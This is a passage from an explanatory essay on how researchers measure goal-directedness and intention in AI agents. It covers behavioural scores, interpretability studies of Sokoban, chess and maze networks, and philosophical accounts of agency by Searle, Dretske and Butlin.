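A score of 1 means the agent used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose the mouse's nose identifies the right direction only 80% of the time. If the mouse always follows its nose, it scores 0.193 on the entropy measure but 1 on this one, because it can't do better.

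The difficult part is finding out how well an agent could do with the abilities it has. Everitt and colleagues break a task into parts and test each part separately. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower using two blocks from a set of three, four or five. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then simulate 10,000 towers built by a model that makes errors of the same size as in that test, and compare their average height with that of the towers the language model actually built.

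They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but then started building. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but not enough to reach the level its abilities allowed.

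These models are several generations old, so their ranking matters less than the evidence that the measure captures something other than skill. No model did perfectly on a task that required planning two towers of equal height and then building them despite random disruptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still got very high goal-directedness scores because they built as well as they had in the separate building test. GPT-4o was almost perfect in that test but did no better than the others on the full task, so it scored lower. The models also ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, and that order mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down.

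The method assumes that models use more of their ability on short tests than on long tasks. If a model used equally little of its ability on both, this would look like low ability, and its score would be too high. Everitt and colleagues think the assumption is plausible because the models performed worse on the longer tasks, and the length of the text didn't explain the drop. The method also needs a task that divides naturally into parts, and the model has to understand how the parts fit together.

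The score measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Developers may also have trained the model to keep its answers short, so a model that measures each block only once may be competently pursuing brevity. Similarly, the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin would score low on seeking coins, however well it played.

### The intention quotient

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, designed their measure for investigating accidents. Given a model of the environment and an outcome such as a collision, a program calculates the lowest and highest probabilities of that outcome that any policy could achieve, and the probability under the agent's own policy. The intention quotient gives the agent's position between the two extremes:

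Intention quotient = (agent's probability − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The denominator, called the scope of agency, measures how much the agent's choices could affect the outcome. For a sequence of states, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients, giving more weight to states with a larger scope.

In their test case, a simulated car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. They counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided the scope was at least 0.5. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope was only 0.18, so it could have done little to change the outcome. They then varied how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. Over 21 scenarios, including the original, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope reached 0.5,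 which counted as evidence that the car meant to hit the pedestrian. A second driving program had a quotient of 0.14. A third stayed at about 0.53 after 100 scenarios, so its result was inconclusive.

The result depends on which alternatives the car's policy is compared with, as it did for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's man choosing a job. Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because the comparison would be unfair. The method also needs an accurate model of everything relevant, and even this one crossing took about 120,000 states to model. It doesn't account for what the car believes, so a car that mistook the pedestrian for a shadow could get the same quotient as one that aimed at them.

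The quotient also doesn't separate intended outcomes from side effects. If picking up the key in the corridor makes a sound, the agent could make the sound certain or avoid it completely, and its policy makes it certain. The quotient for the sound is therefore 1, with the largest possible scope, just as it is for opening the door. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, however, the sound is a side effect. A high quotient shows only that the agent acted as it would have if it had intended the outcome. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) therefore claims only to find evidence of intention, and adds that even a random agent might behave this way by chance.

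The example of the mouse with one move shows how much the measures can differ. The middle column applies if we assume the mouse can find the cheese every time.

| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Entropy measure | Use of abilities | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% of the time | 0.193 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Half the time | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Never | 0.693 | −1 | 0 |

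A score of 0 can therefore mean random behaviour on one measure and consistent avoidance on another.

### The Functional Intentionality Test

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a broader test for deciding how much human oversight an AI system needs. They use "intentionality" for behaviour that resembles intentional action, not for the philosopher's property of being about something. Evaluators give the system a score from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

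| Dimension | What evaluators look for | Score of 0 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keeping to a goal despite distractions | Only reacts | Keeps robust goals across contexts |
| Foresight | Anticipating the results of actions | No anticipation | Reliably forecasts several possible futures |
| Volition | Starting subtasks without being told to | Acts only when prompted | Directs itself across contexts |
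| Temporal commitment | Returning to a plan after interruptions | Abandons tasks at once | Keeps going under hostile disruption |
| Coherence | Steps that fit the goal, and explanations that fit the steps | Contradicts itself | Consistent across contexts |

The average of the five scores determines a system's level, from 0 to 4. Level 3 starts at an average of 3, and level 4 starts at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that a hypothetical program that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision would score 3.0. At that level, they would require a lawyer to approve the important clauses in its contracts.

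Temporal commitment is central to Bratman's account of intention, but none of the formulas above tests for it directly. A simple average also lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. A system with no foresight and full marks on every other dimension would score 3.2 and reach level 3, although foreseeing the result is one of Ashton's requirements for intent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence as separate dimensions in its survey of ways to evaluate agents.

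Chiappetta and Mahari call their test a proposal, not a validated benchmark. Nobody has yet shown that different evaluators would give the same system similar scores, and a system might behave differently during testing.

### Can any of this be objective?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Several of their objections to behavioural measures use variations of the example of a mouse and its cheese.

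In one case, the maze contains no cheese. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one pursuing its goal perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues partly answer this by proving that an agent scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in that maze, so all behaviour counts as equally directed at cheese. This objection is less damaging if we treat the score as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues do, because a maze without cheese gives no evidence either way. Even a hungry mouse searching every corner would score 0, and the observer would have to put cheese in the maze to find out whether the mouse wanted it.

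In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. If the utility function records only whether the mouse falls in, the entropy score is again 0. But if it also records which side the mouse enters from, a mouse that always goes left could get the maximum score for wanting to fall in from the right. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this result depends on how the observer describes the situation.

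They suggest that Everitt and colleagues' method might handle such cases because it accounts for what the agent can do. However, if every policy does equally well, the best possible score equals the random score, and the formula divides zero by zero. The intention quotient has the same problem, but the scope of agency is then 0, which the observer can take as a warning not to draw a conclusion. Everitt and colleagues' method would benefit from a similar warning.

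The objection about how finely we describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece or any piece, and might want to eat it now or keep it for later. Each added condition gives a slightly different goal, and many of these goals predict the same behaviour. An observer can separate some of them by intervening, for example by swapping the cheddar for mozzarella or putting the cheese behind glass until tomorrow. But there is always a finer description that the observer hasn't tested, and we have already seen in CliffWorld that the narrowest description can get the highest score. None of the measures includes a rule for when to stop refining the goal.

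Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the maze. The mice move simultaneously, and each can see what the other decides. Each decision then depends on the other, which creates a loop in the causal diagram. The standard calculations don't allow loops, but this one is avoidable. If the mice move at the same moment, neither can react to the other's move, and if they take turns, a diagram with separate variables for each turn has no loop.

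The deeper difficulty is that agents may act strategically. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell, and its rival has to work out which. Game theorists have methods for such problems, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Cano Córdoba and colleagues argue that when we study one agent, we can treat the others as part of its environment if we know how likely each of their actions is. This works for a game character whose opponents follow fixed policies, but much less well when the opponents learn from the agent's behaviour. It also can't represent an intention that several agents share.

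Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits an observer's model, so it is not a property of the system alone. They still see value in the measures, but they want researchers to state their assumptions prominently and to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents. Orseau and colleagues already accept much of this, and so could anyone who agrees with Dennett that having a goal means being predictable in a certain way. Two observers who choose the same goal, environment and alternatives will also calculate the same score, so the result isn't a matter of taste once they have made those choices.

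Before calculating a score, researchers have to guess which features of the world a network's goals concern. A realist such as List would want something to settle such choices. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers might discover these features if they could reverse-engineer what the network has learned.

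## Looking for goals and plans inside the network

Whether reverse-engineering a network could settle what its goals are depends on what a goal is. On a representational account, a goal is an internal state that stands for an outcome and causes the behaviour that brings it about. Davidson's primary reasons are causes of roughly this kind, and a belief-desire-intention program stores its goals as separate entries. On a dispositional account, having a goal means being disposed to behave in a certain pattern, whatever produces it. Dennett's view is dispositional in this sense, since it requires no explicit goal inside the machine. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the accounts also differ on whether more than one answer can be right. If a reason is a cause inside the agent, there is a fact about which reason the agent acted on, but if a reason is the best explanation someone could give, several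 explanations can be right at once, as long as each predicts well in its own context.

Evidence from inside a network is useful on either account. On a representational account, it is the most direct possible evidence of a goal. Someone who holds a dispositional account can still use it to predict what the agent would do in untested situations.

Researchers can find three things inside a network, and they are easy to confuse. The network's activity may contain information. The network may use that information, so that changing it changes what the agent does. And an internal state may work as a goal, which means it determines what the agent is trying to bring about.

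If a network plays the corridor game from pictures, with the key in a new place each time, its activity will almost certainly contain a record of the key's position, because the picture shows it. If we altered this record and the agent walked to the wrong place, we would know that the network uses it. But the record would still be more like a belief about where the key is than a desire to have it. If a state worked as a goal, we could alter it to make the agent ignore the key or fetch something else, without changing the agent's record of where everything is.

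### A Sokoban player's plans

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues built a model-free agent that plays Sokoban well. The agent has a memory and runs its network several times before each move. Agents of this type solve more levels when given extra time to compute, which looks like planning, though a large collection of learned rules of thumb might have the same effect.

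Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside an agent of this type. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by these plans when it acts. This definition doesn't require the agent to have an explicit model of the game.

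Their version of Sokoban has an 8 × 8 board with four boxes and four targets. They guessed that the network would plan square by square, and looked for two concepts that apply to each square. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right, and never, which means the agent won't do it later in the game.

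These values depend on what the agent does later, so Bush and colleagues let it play 3,000 episodes, recorded the network's activity, and filled in the values afterwards. They trained linear probes on these records and tested them on another 1,000 episodes with different levels. A linear probe only multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the results. The main probes received only the 32 numbers that a layer of the network holds for the square in question, so they had little capacity to compute a plan themselves.

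The researchers also trained probes of the same kind on the board alone, and these did far worse. Most squares have the value "never", so the scoring gave all five values equal weight to prevent a probe from doing well by always predicting "never". Adding the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input helped the board probes a good deal but the network probes hardly at all. The network therefore seems to store its plan for each square in the matching place in its memory.

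The decoded values, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, with an occasional arrow missing. In the first few moves of a level, Bush and colleagues saw several paths grow at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In one level, the arrows first marked a shorter route that couldn't work, then changed to a longer one that could. In another, the arrows from a box changed to lead to a different target.

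These examples suggest that the agent evaluates and revises its plans, but the researchers picked them out, and a vanished arrow doesn't show what removed it. In a more systematic test over 1,000 episodes, the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The decoded plans got steadily closer to what the agent later did. A search that improves with time would have this effect, but so would a network that was merely settling on a decision, because the score measures agreement with the agent's later moves and not the quality of the plan.

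### Changing the plan

A probe can succeed even if the agent makes no use of what the probe reads. The arrows in the Sokoban network might have only accompanied some other process that chose the moves. To find out, Bush and colleagues had to change the arrows and see whether the agent's behaviour changed too.

For each value of a concept, a probe learns a list of 32 numbers that represents this value in the network's activity. The researchers added these lists to the activity while the agent was playing. They designed levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one. In one set, the agent chose a route for walking to the boxes, and in the other, a route for pushing the last box. Without this intervention, it took the short route. The researchers added the list for "never" at the squares on the short route and the list for the correct direction at the start of the long route.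 They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

They tried this on 200 levels of each kind, made from 25 designs in eight orientations, and compared the results with those from adding random marks of about the same strength.

| Layer changed | Long walk, probe's marks | Long walk, random marks | Long push, probe's marks | Long push, random marks |
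|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random marks worked surprisingly often, perhaps because disturbing the short way is sometimes enough to send the agent the long way. Their success varied greatly between random sets, but the probe's marks did much better in every layer. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the decoded plan also changed to fit the long way.

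So the network uses its plan. But the interventions changed only the means. The agent still put every box on a target, as the definition of success required, so the arrows are good candidates for sub-goals. The experiment did not look for a state that sets the final goal and could be altered to make the agent do something other than solve the level. The researchers also renewed the "never" marks at every step, so we can't tell whether an altered plan would have lasted by itself, as a commitment in Bratman's sense would.

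*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how a similar Sokoban network builds its plans. The network stores future moves in particular parts of its memory, called path channels. The connections between these channels encode how each action changes a position, so the network can extend a path from a box or a target one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, which lets an alternative path take over.

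This is better evidence of evaluation than the vanishing arrows, because it identifies what erases a bad path. It also shows that a model-free agent had learned part of a model of its game. These connections are much closer than anything in the corridor agent's table to the belief that forms part of Davidson's primary reason, but it is a further question whether this kind of planning amounts to acting for reasons.

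### Looking ahead in chess

Sokoban networks are small, and researchers train them largely to study them. Leela Chess Zero, by contrast, is a leading chess program whose network has about 109 million adjustable numbers. The network normally works with a search program that explores possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. On its own, the network picks a move in a single pass through its 15 layers. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker version of it does not.

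In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Leela stores separate activity for each square of the board. The researchers ran it on this position and on a slightly altered one, then copied the activity for one square at a time from the altered run into the original. In the middle layers, copying the activity for h4, where the rook would land a turn later, reduced Leela's chance of choosing the knight move the most.

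The pattern held across the puzzles. In layer 10, disturbing the square where the player's second move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. For the most sensitive of the other 61 squares, the equivalent cut was from 50% to 37%. That comparison leaves out the altered square and the square where the first move lands, which obviously matter. The researchers also removed a single number, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, that controls how much information passes from the second move's square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less. A probe identified the second move's square 92% of the time, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of the network.

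These results show that Leela uses information about a future move, but not that it plans in Bush and colleagues' sense, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does. In a set of 609 puzzles, disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often led the network to choose another. Cruz also found traces of later moves, up to the player's fourth, although probes detected the fourth poorly. The future squares mattered much more in some types of position than in others, so Leela may look ahead in some positions and rely on rules of thumb in others.

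The network may find the winning line and still play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped calculating after each layer. In many puzzles, the right move was Leela's first choice at an earlier layer but not at the final one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, nearly half of which end in checkmate.

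Look-ahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. Repeating Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results with somewhat smaller effects, and a probe identified the player's second move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the part of Leela that estimates the chance of winning gave a higher estimate after the right move than after the move Leela chose. The CoinRun agent had a similar mismatch between the part that estimated rewards and the part that selected actions.

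The right moves in the forgotten puzzles were usually sacrifices, but Leela's last layers increasingly favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activity in a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles. With the same change, on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more but failed 129 it had previously solved.

The winning line in a forgotten puzzle raises the probability of the winning move, but it doesn't control what Leela plays the way an intention in Bratman's sense would. It is more like an option that someone has worked out and then not taken. So finding a plan inside a network, and even showing that it has some influence, doesn't establish that the agent intends to carry it out.

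### Information that may not be used

In other agents, researchers have found goal-related information but have not been able to show that it affects behaviour. In one exploratory study, researchers trained a model-free agent with about five million weights to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft where an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Many achievements in the game depend on earlier ones. For example, a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The researchers used probes to predict which item the agent would gather or make next and which achievement it would complete.

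The probes were accurate, but so were probes that saw only the agent's view of the game and its inventory, because the view and inventory usually make the next step obvious. Without this comparison, the first probes' accuracy could have looked like a discovery of the agent's sub-goals. The researchers then added the probes' marks to the agent's activity, as Bush and colleagues had done in Sokoban, but this did not make the agent pursue other items.

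Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes in the study where the language model GPT-OSS-20B sometimes collected useless keys. The model did equally well when they rotated or reflected a grid or swapped the start and the target, so its success didn't depend on incidental features of the layout. They then trained a small network as a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason in words about its next move. This probe labelled about 70% to 75% of the squares correctly, while a linear probe managed only 39% on a medium-sized grid. The reconstructed maps placed the model and the target within about two squares of their true positions on average, but they recorded the walls poorly.

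Such a map could help show whether a wrong move comes from a lack of goal-directedness or from inaccurate information. If the model moves away from the target because its map shows the target in the wrong place, the move may still be directed at the target. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that inaccurate maps, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the failures.

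This figure is hard to interpret because two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid, so some wrong moves would fit a blurred map by chance. In most conditions, the real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did. The decoded map did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the target, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

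Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 42% of the time before the model reasoned and 66% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It rarely got longer sequences right. Before reasoning, it predicted the first five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. After reasoning, the model's internal activity contained more information about the next few moves and less about the map and later moves, perhaps because the model had shifted from surveying the grid to choosing a step.

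Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's behaviour by copying in activity from a grid with the model or the target in a different place. Changing one layer at the positions where their probes had read the map had no effect. The behaviour changed only when they replaced the activity in all the layers at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it outputs its move. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is similar to showing it another grid, so this result doesn't establish that the decoded maps or plans guide its moves.

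Agents may also encode where other agents are going. *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022) describes three agents that have to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. A linear probe trained on the activity in the first of an agent's two hidden layers predicted which landmark another agent would end up covering. It was right 55% to 80% of the time, and its accuracy rose as the episode went on. Chance is 33%, and a linear probe given the agent's observations instead did little better. The network had therefore turned the other agents' positions into a more explicit representation of where they were going. Predictions from the second layer were less accurate.

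The study treats another agent's final landmark as its intention. But an agent could often predict that landmark by assuming that everyone goes to the nearest one, without representing anyone's aims. The researchers didn't alter the network's activity to see whether the agent would choose a different landmark. They did pair agents trained by the standard method with two partners that each always went to their own fixed landmark. When the remaining landmark was the trained agent's least favourite, the group did much worse. Those agents evidently made limited use of whatever they encoded about their partners, although the probe results came from agents trained with a modified method that weakened such preferences.

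### A record of the cheese or a desire for it

Langosco and colleagues built mazes that allow a closer test of whether a state works as a goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that had trained with cheese somewhere in the top right-hand corner of each maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes separated, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82% accuracy. The agent was more likely to reach cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the length of the path. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues at least two goals, depending on the maze.

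About halfway through the network, the researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels track the cheese. Each of these channels is a grid of numbers with high values where the cheese is. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, the swap changed the agent's preferred move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the swap changed it in 11%.

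They could also steer the agent by setting one of 32,768 numbers to a high value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but it was harder to steer to places far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the cheese itself had a stronger effect, so other parts of the network must track it too.

Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, and the results show that the network uses them. But an agent whose goal hadn't changed would also walk to the wrong place if it had a false belief about where the cheese was.

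Another of their interventions looks more like weakening a desire. They recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activity as the agent moved. This made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. However, it often had the same effect as stopping the network from detecting the cheese, and adding the difference instead didn't make the agent seek cheese more. We would expect both results if the intervention had altered the network's record of the cheese, since an agent that already detects the cheese gains nothing from a second signal that it is there.

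A cleaner test would need an agent that pursues different things in the same maze. If it could go for either cheese or a gem, researchers could look for a state that switches it from one to the other while its record of both positions stays the same. The manager-worker design has such a state, the direction that the Manager sends to the Worker, because its designers put it there. The maze agent had no comparable signal to learn from, and its tendency to approach cheese may be a fixed habit built into its connections.

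After their probes failed, the Craftax researchers tried changing the agent's weights. They retrained copies of the agent, each with a single new reward, such as one for killing cows, making torches or placing stones on water. They found the weights that had changed most in each copy and put them into the original agent. Copying 500 to 50,000 of the five million weights was enough to make the original do as well as the retrained copy at the new task. Combining the weights for two tasks usually produced an agent that did both.

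The weights for hunting zombies overlapped heavily with those for hunting skeletons, as one would expect if they served a common purpose. The researchers nevertheless interpret them as goal-specific reflexes, because they found no general planner they could redirect to any goal. The experiment shows how little of a network has to change to give an agent a new pursuit. But because the weights came from training on the new reward, the experiment doesn't show that the original agent had a goal of killing cows or that anyone had located its existing goals.

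### A classifier for goal-directedness

All these studies began with a particular goal or plan to look for. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) propose a way to detect whether a system is goal-directed without first guessing what its goal is. They compare how likely a policy would be if it came from optimising some randomly chosen reward with how likely it would be if somebody had picked it at random:

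G = P(policy | optimised for a random reward) / P(policy | picked at random)

A mouse with two squares, A and B, shows how this works. On each turn, it either stays where it is or crosses to the other square, so it has four possible policies. If one is picked at random, each has a probability of ¼. If each square instead gives a random reward, then apart from exact ties, the best policy is to go to the square with the higher reward and stay there. That policy is either "end up at A" or "end up at B", each with a probability of ½, so each scores ½ ÷ ¼, or 2. Always staying put and always crossing both score 0, because neither is the best policy when the rewards differ.

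Xu and Rivera also use a stricter version that rewards only a few of the possible steps. A policy that is optimal for sparse rewards must account for consequences further ahead. It also resembles the pursuit of a simple goal more closely than a policy that is optimal only for elaborate rewards covering every step.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly in larger environments, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies of both kinds and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a policy a probability p of having come from optimisation, then G = p / (1 − p). For the mouse that ends up at A, an ideal classifier would give p = 2/3, so G is again (2/3) / (1/3) = 2.

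The first experiment used 10,000 small generated environments, each with ten states and four actions. The best clue to whether a policy had been optimised was how often it stayed in the same state, which optimised policies did less. The classifier used features of the policy and the environment, so it did not use a network's internals.

The researchers fine-tuned versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some versions received feedback on every token of the answer (a token is a word or part of a word), and others on just one random token. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity learned to separate the two groups, and it still worked on models fine-tuned with a different set of mathematics problems. It also placed models that had received feedback on ten tokens between the two groups, as it should have.

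The classifier evidently detected something about the training, but probably not goal-directedness. Feedback on one random token is sparse, but it still teaches the model to predict that token and does not reward it for bringing about a distant outcome. Xu and Rivera describe the set-up as only analogous to sparse rewards and their evidence as preliminary. They also say it is hard to establish which systems are goal-directed, and without known examples nobody can check whether the classifier is right.

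Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems can represent the same goal internally in quite different ways, and that a single system may represent it in several. This counts heavily against a general detector, because a classifier trained on some networks may fail on others that pursue goals equally well. The objection matters less for Bush and colleagues, who trained their probes on the one agent whose plans they wanted to detect.

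To support the objection, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and tested whether classifiers could tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. However, Xu and Rivera's classifier for language models uses a model's activity rather than its raw weights, and networks with very different weights can produce similar activity. Also, a network that sorts points into two groups doesn't pursue anything. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the type of classifier might explain the result, although linear and non-linear classifiers both failed.

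They also doubt that a goal-directed system needs to represent its goal. They cite Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), who found that mice encode their progress through a task. If a game-playing agent did the same, a researcher looking for a representation of the open door might find only a record of progress towards it.

Their remaining objection is that a goal may depend partly on the world outside the agent. They imagine a mouse searching for cheese but aware only of searching for something yellow. Langosco and colleagues' agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line is a similar case. In mazes that contained only yellow lines, a probe couldn't have shown whether the network was tracking lines or yellow things. The researchers found out by putting the gem in the maze.

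## Whether training can give an agent goals of its own

An agent's goal might also depend on the world outside it because the goal belongs to somebody else. The corridor's designers wanted a program that opens the door, and they chose the reward to produce one. A critic could accept everything researchers have found inside trained networks and still say that only the designers wanted the door open.

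The best-known argument for this view is in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle thinks it comes naturally to us to say that an automatic door knows when to open because "our tools are extensions of our purposes", even though the door itself knows nothing. His subject is intentionality, the property of being about something, and he counts intentions among the mental states that have it. A machine without intentionality would therefore have no intentions.

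Searle holds that any intentionality a computer appears to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. Philosophers often call the intentionality that people have original, and the borrowed kind derived. According to SIUE's *Searle*, a set of teaching notes, a chess computer that "wants" to take the bishop has at most derived intentionality, which depends on its programmers.

### A person following the learning rule

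Searle supports his view with a thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. The person receives slips of Chinese writing, uses the rulebook to match the symbols by their shapes, and sends out answers as good as a native speaker's. The person still doesn't understand a word, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. He argues that putting the room inside a robot wouldn't help, because the input from the robot's camera would only be more symbols.

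We can adapt the example to learning by giving the person the corridor agent's job. Each slip now shows a symbol for the state and a number. The person uses the Q-learning rule to update a sheet of estimates, then sends out one of two marks. After enough slips, the sheet has 7.29 in the right place and a door opens, but the person doesn't know the door exists. Searle could therefore grant that the agent learned its table by itself and still deny that anything in the table is about a key.

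Defenders of machine understanding reply that the person is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rules, do all the work in their head and still not understand. He thinks that a manufactured machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff. Defenders who appeal to learning therefore have to show that it can connect an agent's internal states to the world without anyone interpreting them.

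### Dretske's bird

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to show this. As Butlin sets out his account, an output counts as an action if it meets three conditions:

1. The system has an internal state that is correlated with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

In Dretske's example, a bird learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. When the bird pecks at some pellets while exploring and finds that they taste good, a connection forms between that state and pecking. The state now makes the bird peck, partly because it was correlated with red pellets in the past. For that reason, Dretske is willing to call it a belief that red pellets are there, whether or not anyone interprets it that way.

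The corridor agent meets the same conditions. Whenever the agent is at position 0 with the key, the program uses one particular row of the table. The agent learned to step right when that row is in use because the row's use correlates with holding the key. If the program had chosen at random between the rows for having and lacking the key, both rows would have ended up with the same estimates.

Searle could point out that the sheet in the room has the same history, and that the person using it still knows nothing about keys. Dretske holds that the right history makes the state a belief anyway. But in 1993 he wrote that artificial intelligence was impossible, because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed learning in artificial networks.

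### Butlin's image classifier

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, meets all three, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. During training, some pattern of its activity becomes correlated with pictures of pandas, and because of this correlation, the network learns to answer "panda" when the pattern occurs.

Butlin therefore also requires that the learning process use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and that it work to increase a particular kind of feedback over a whole series of steps. This means the system must learn some of its outputs because of what they make possible later. AlexNet doesn't meet this requirement, because its answer about one picture has no effect on the next picture. In the corridor, stepping left from the start brings no reward, but the agent learned to do it because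 it puts the door within reach.

Whether an agent meets this requirement depends on its learning rule as well as its behaviour. With a bonus for the key and a discount of 0, the agent still steps left from the start, but only because the key brings an immediate reward, so by Butlin's test this step is not an action. He takes the same view of programs that learn which of several slot machines pays best, since their choices don't change the situation they face next.

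| System | How its behaviour arose | An agent, for Butlin? |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Learned from correct answers | No |
| Robot programmed to cross one maze | Written by a programmer | No |
| Planner with a ready-made model of the game | Calculated, without learning | No |
| The corridor's Q-learner | Learned from later rewards | Yes |
| The same Q-learner after training stops | Learned from later rewards | Yes |
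| Network trained to copy the Q-learner's moves | Learned from correct answers | No |

The last two systems behave identically, but Butlin distinguishes them by their histories. In the Q-learner, sensitivity to later rewards shaped the table. The copying network learned only which move was correct in each state, and the reasons those moves were correct played no part in its learning. Butlin accepts that, for the same reason, if a perfect replica of a living adult formed by chance in a swamp, it would not be an agent at first.

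A programmer could solve the corridor on paper and type in the same table. The typed table would produce the same behaviour as the learned one in every situation, including any test, but on this view only the system with the learned table would have a goal. Knowing whether the table was learned or typed can help explain how the agent came to step left, but it can't help anyone predict what the agent will do next.

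Butlin also distinguishes goals from functions like the heart's. Training can give functions to parts of a network, but Butlin attributes goals only to whole systems, and only when training has selected their outputs for contributing to later reward. He says this account doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. So even if the Q-learner has a goal on this account, that doesn't show that it intends anything.

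### Acting for reasons

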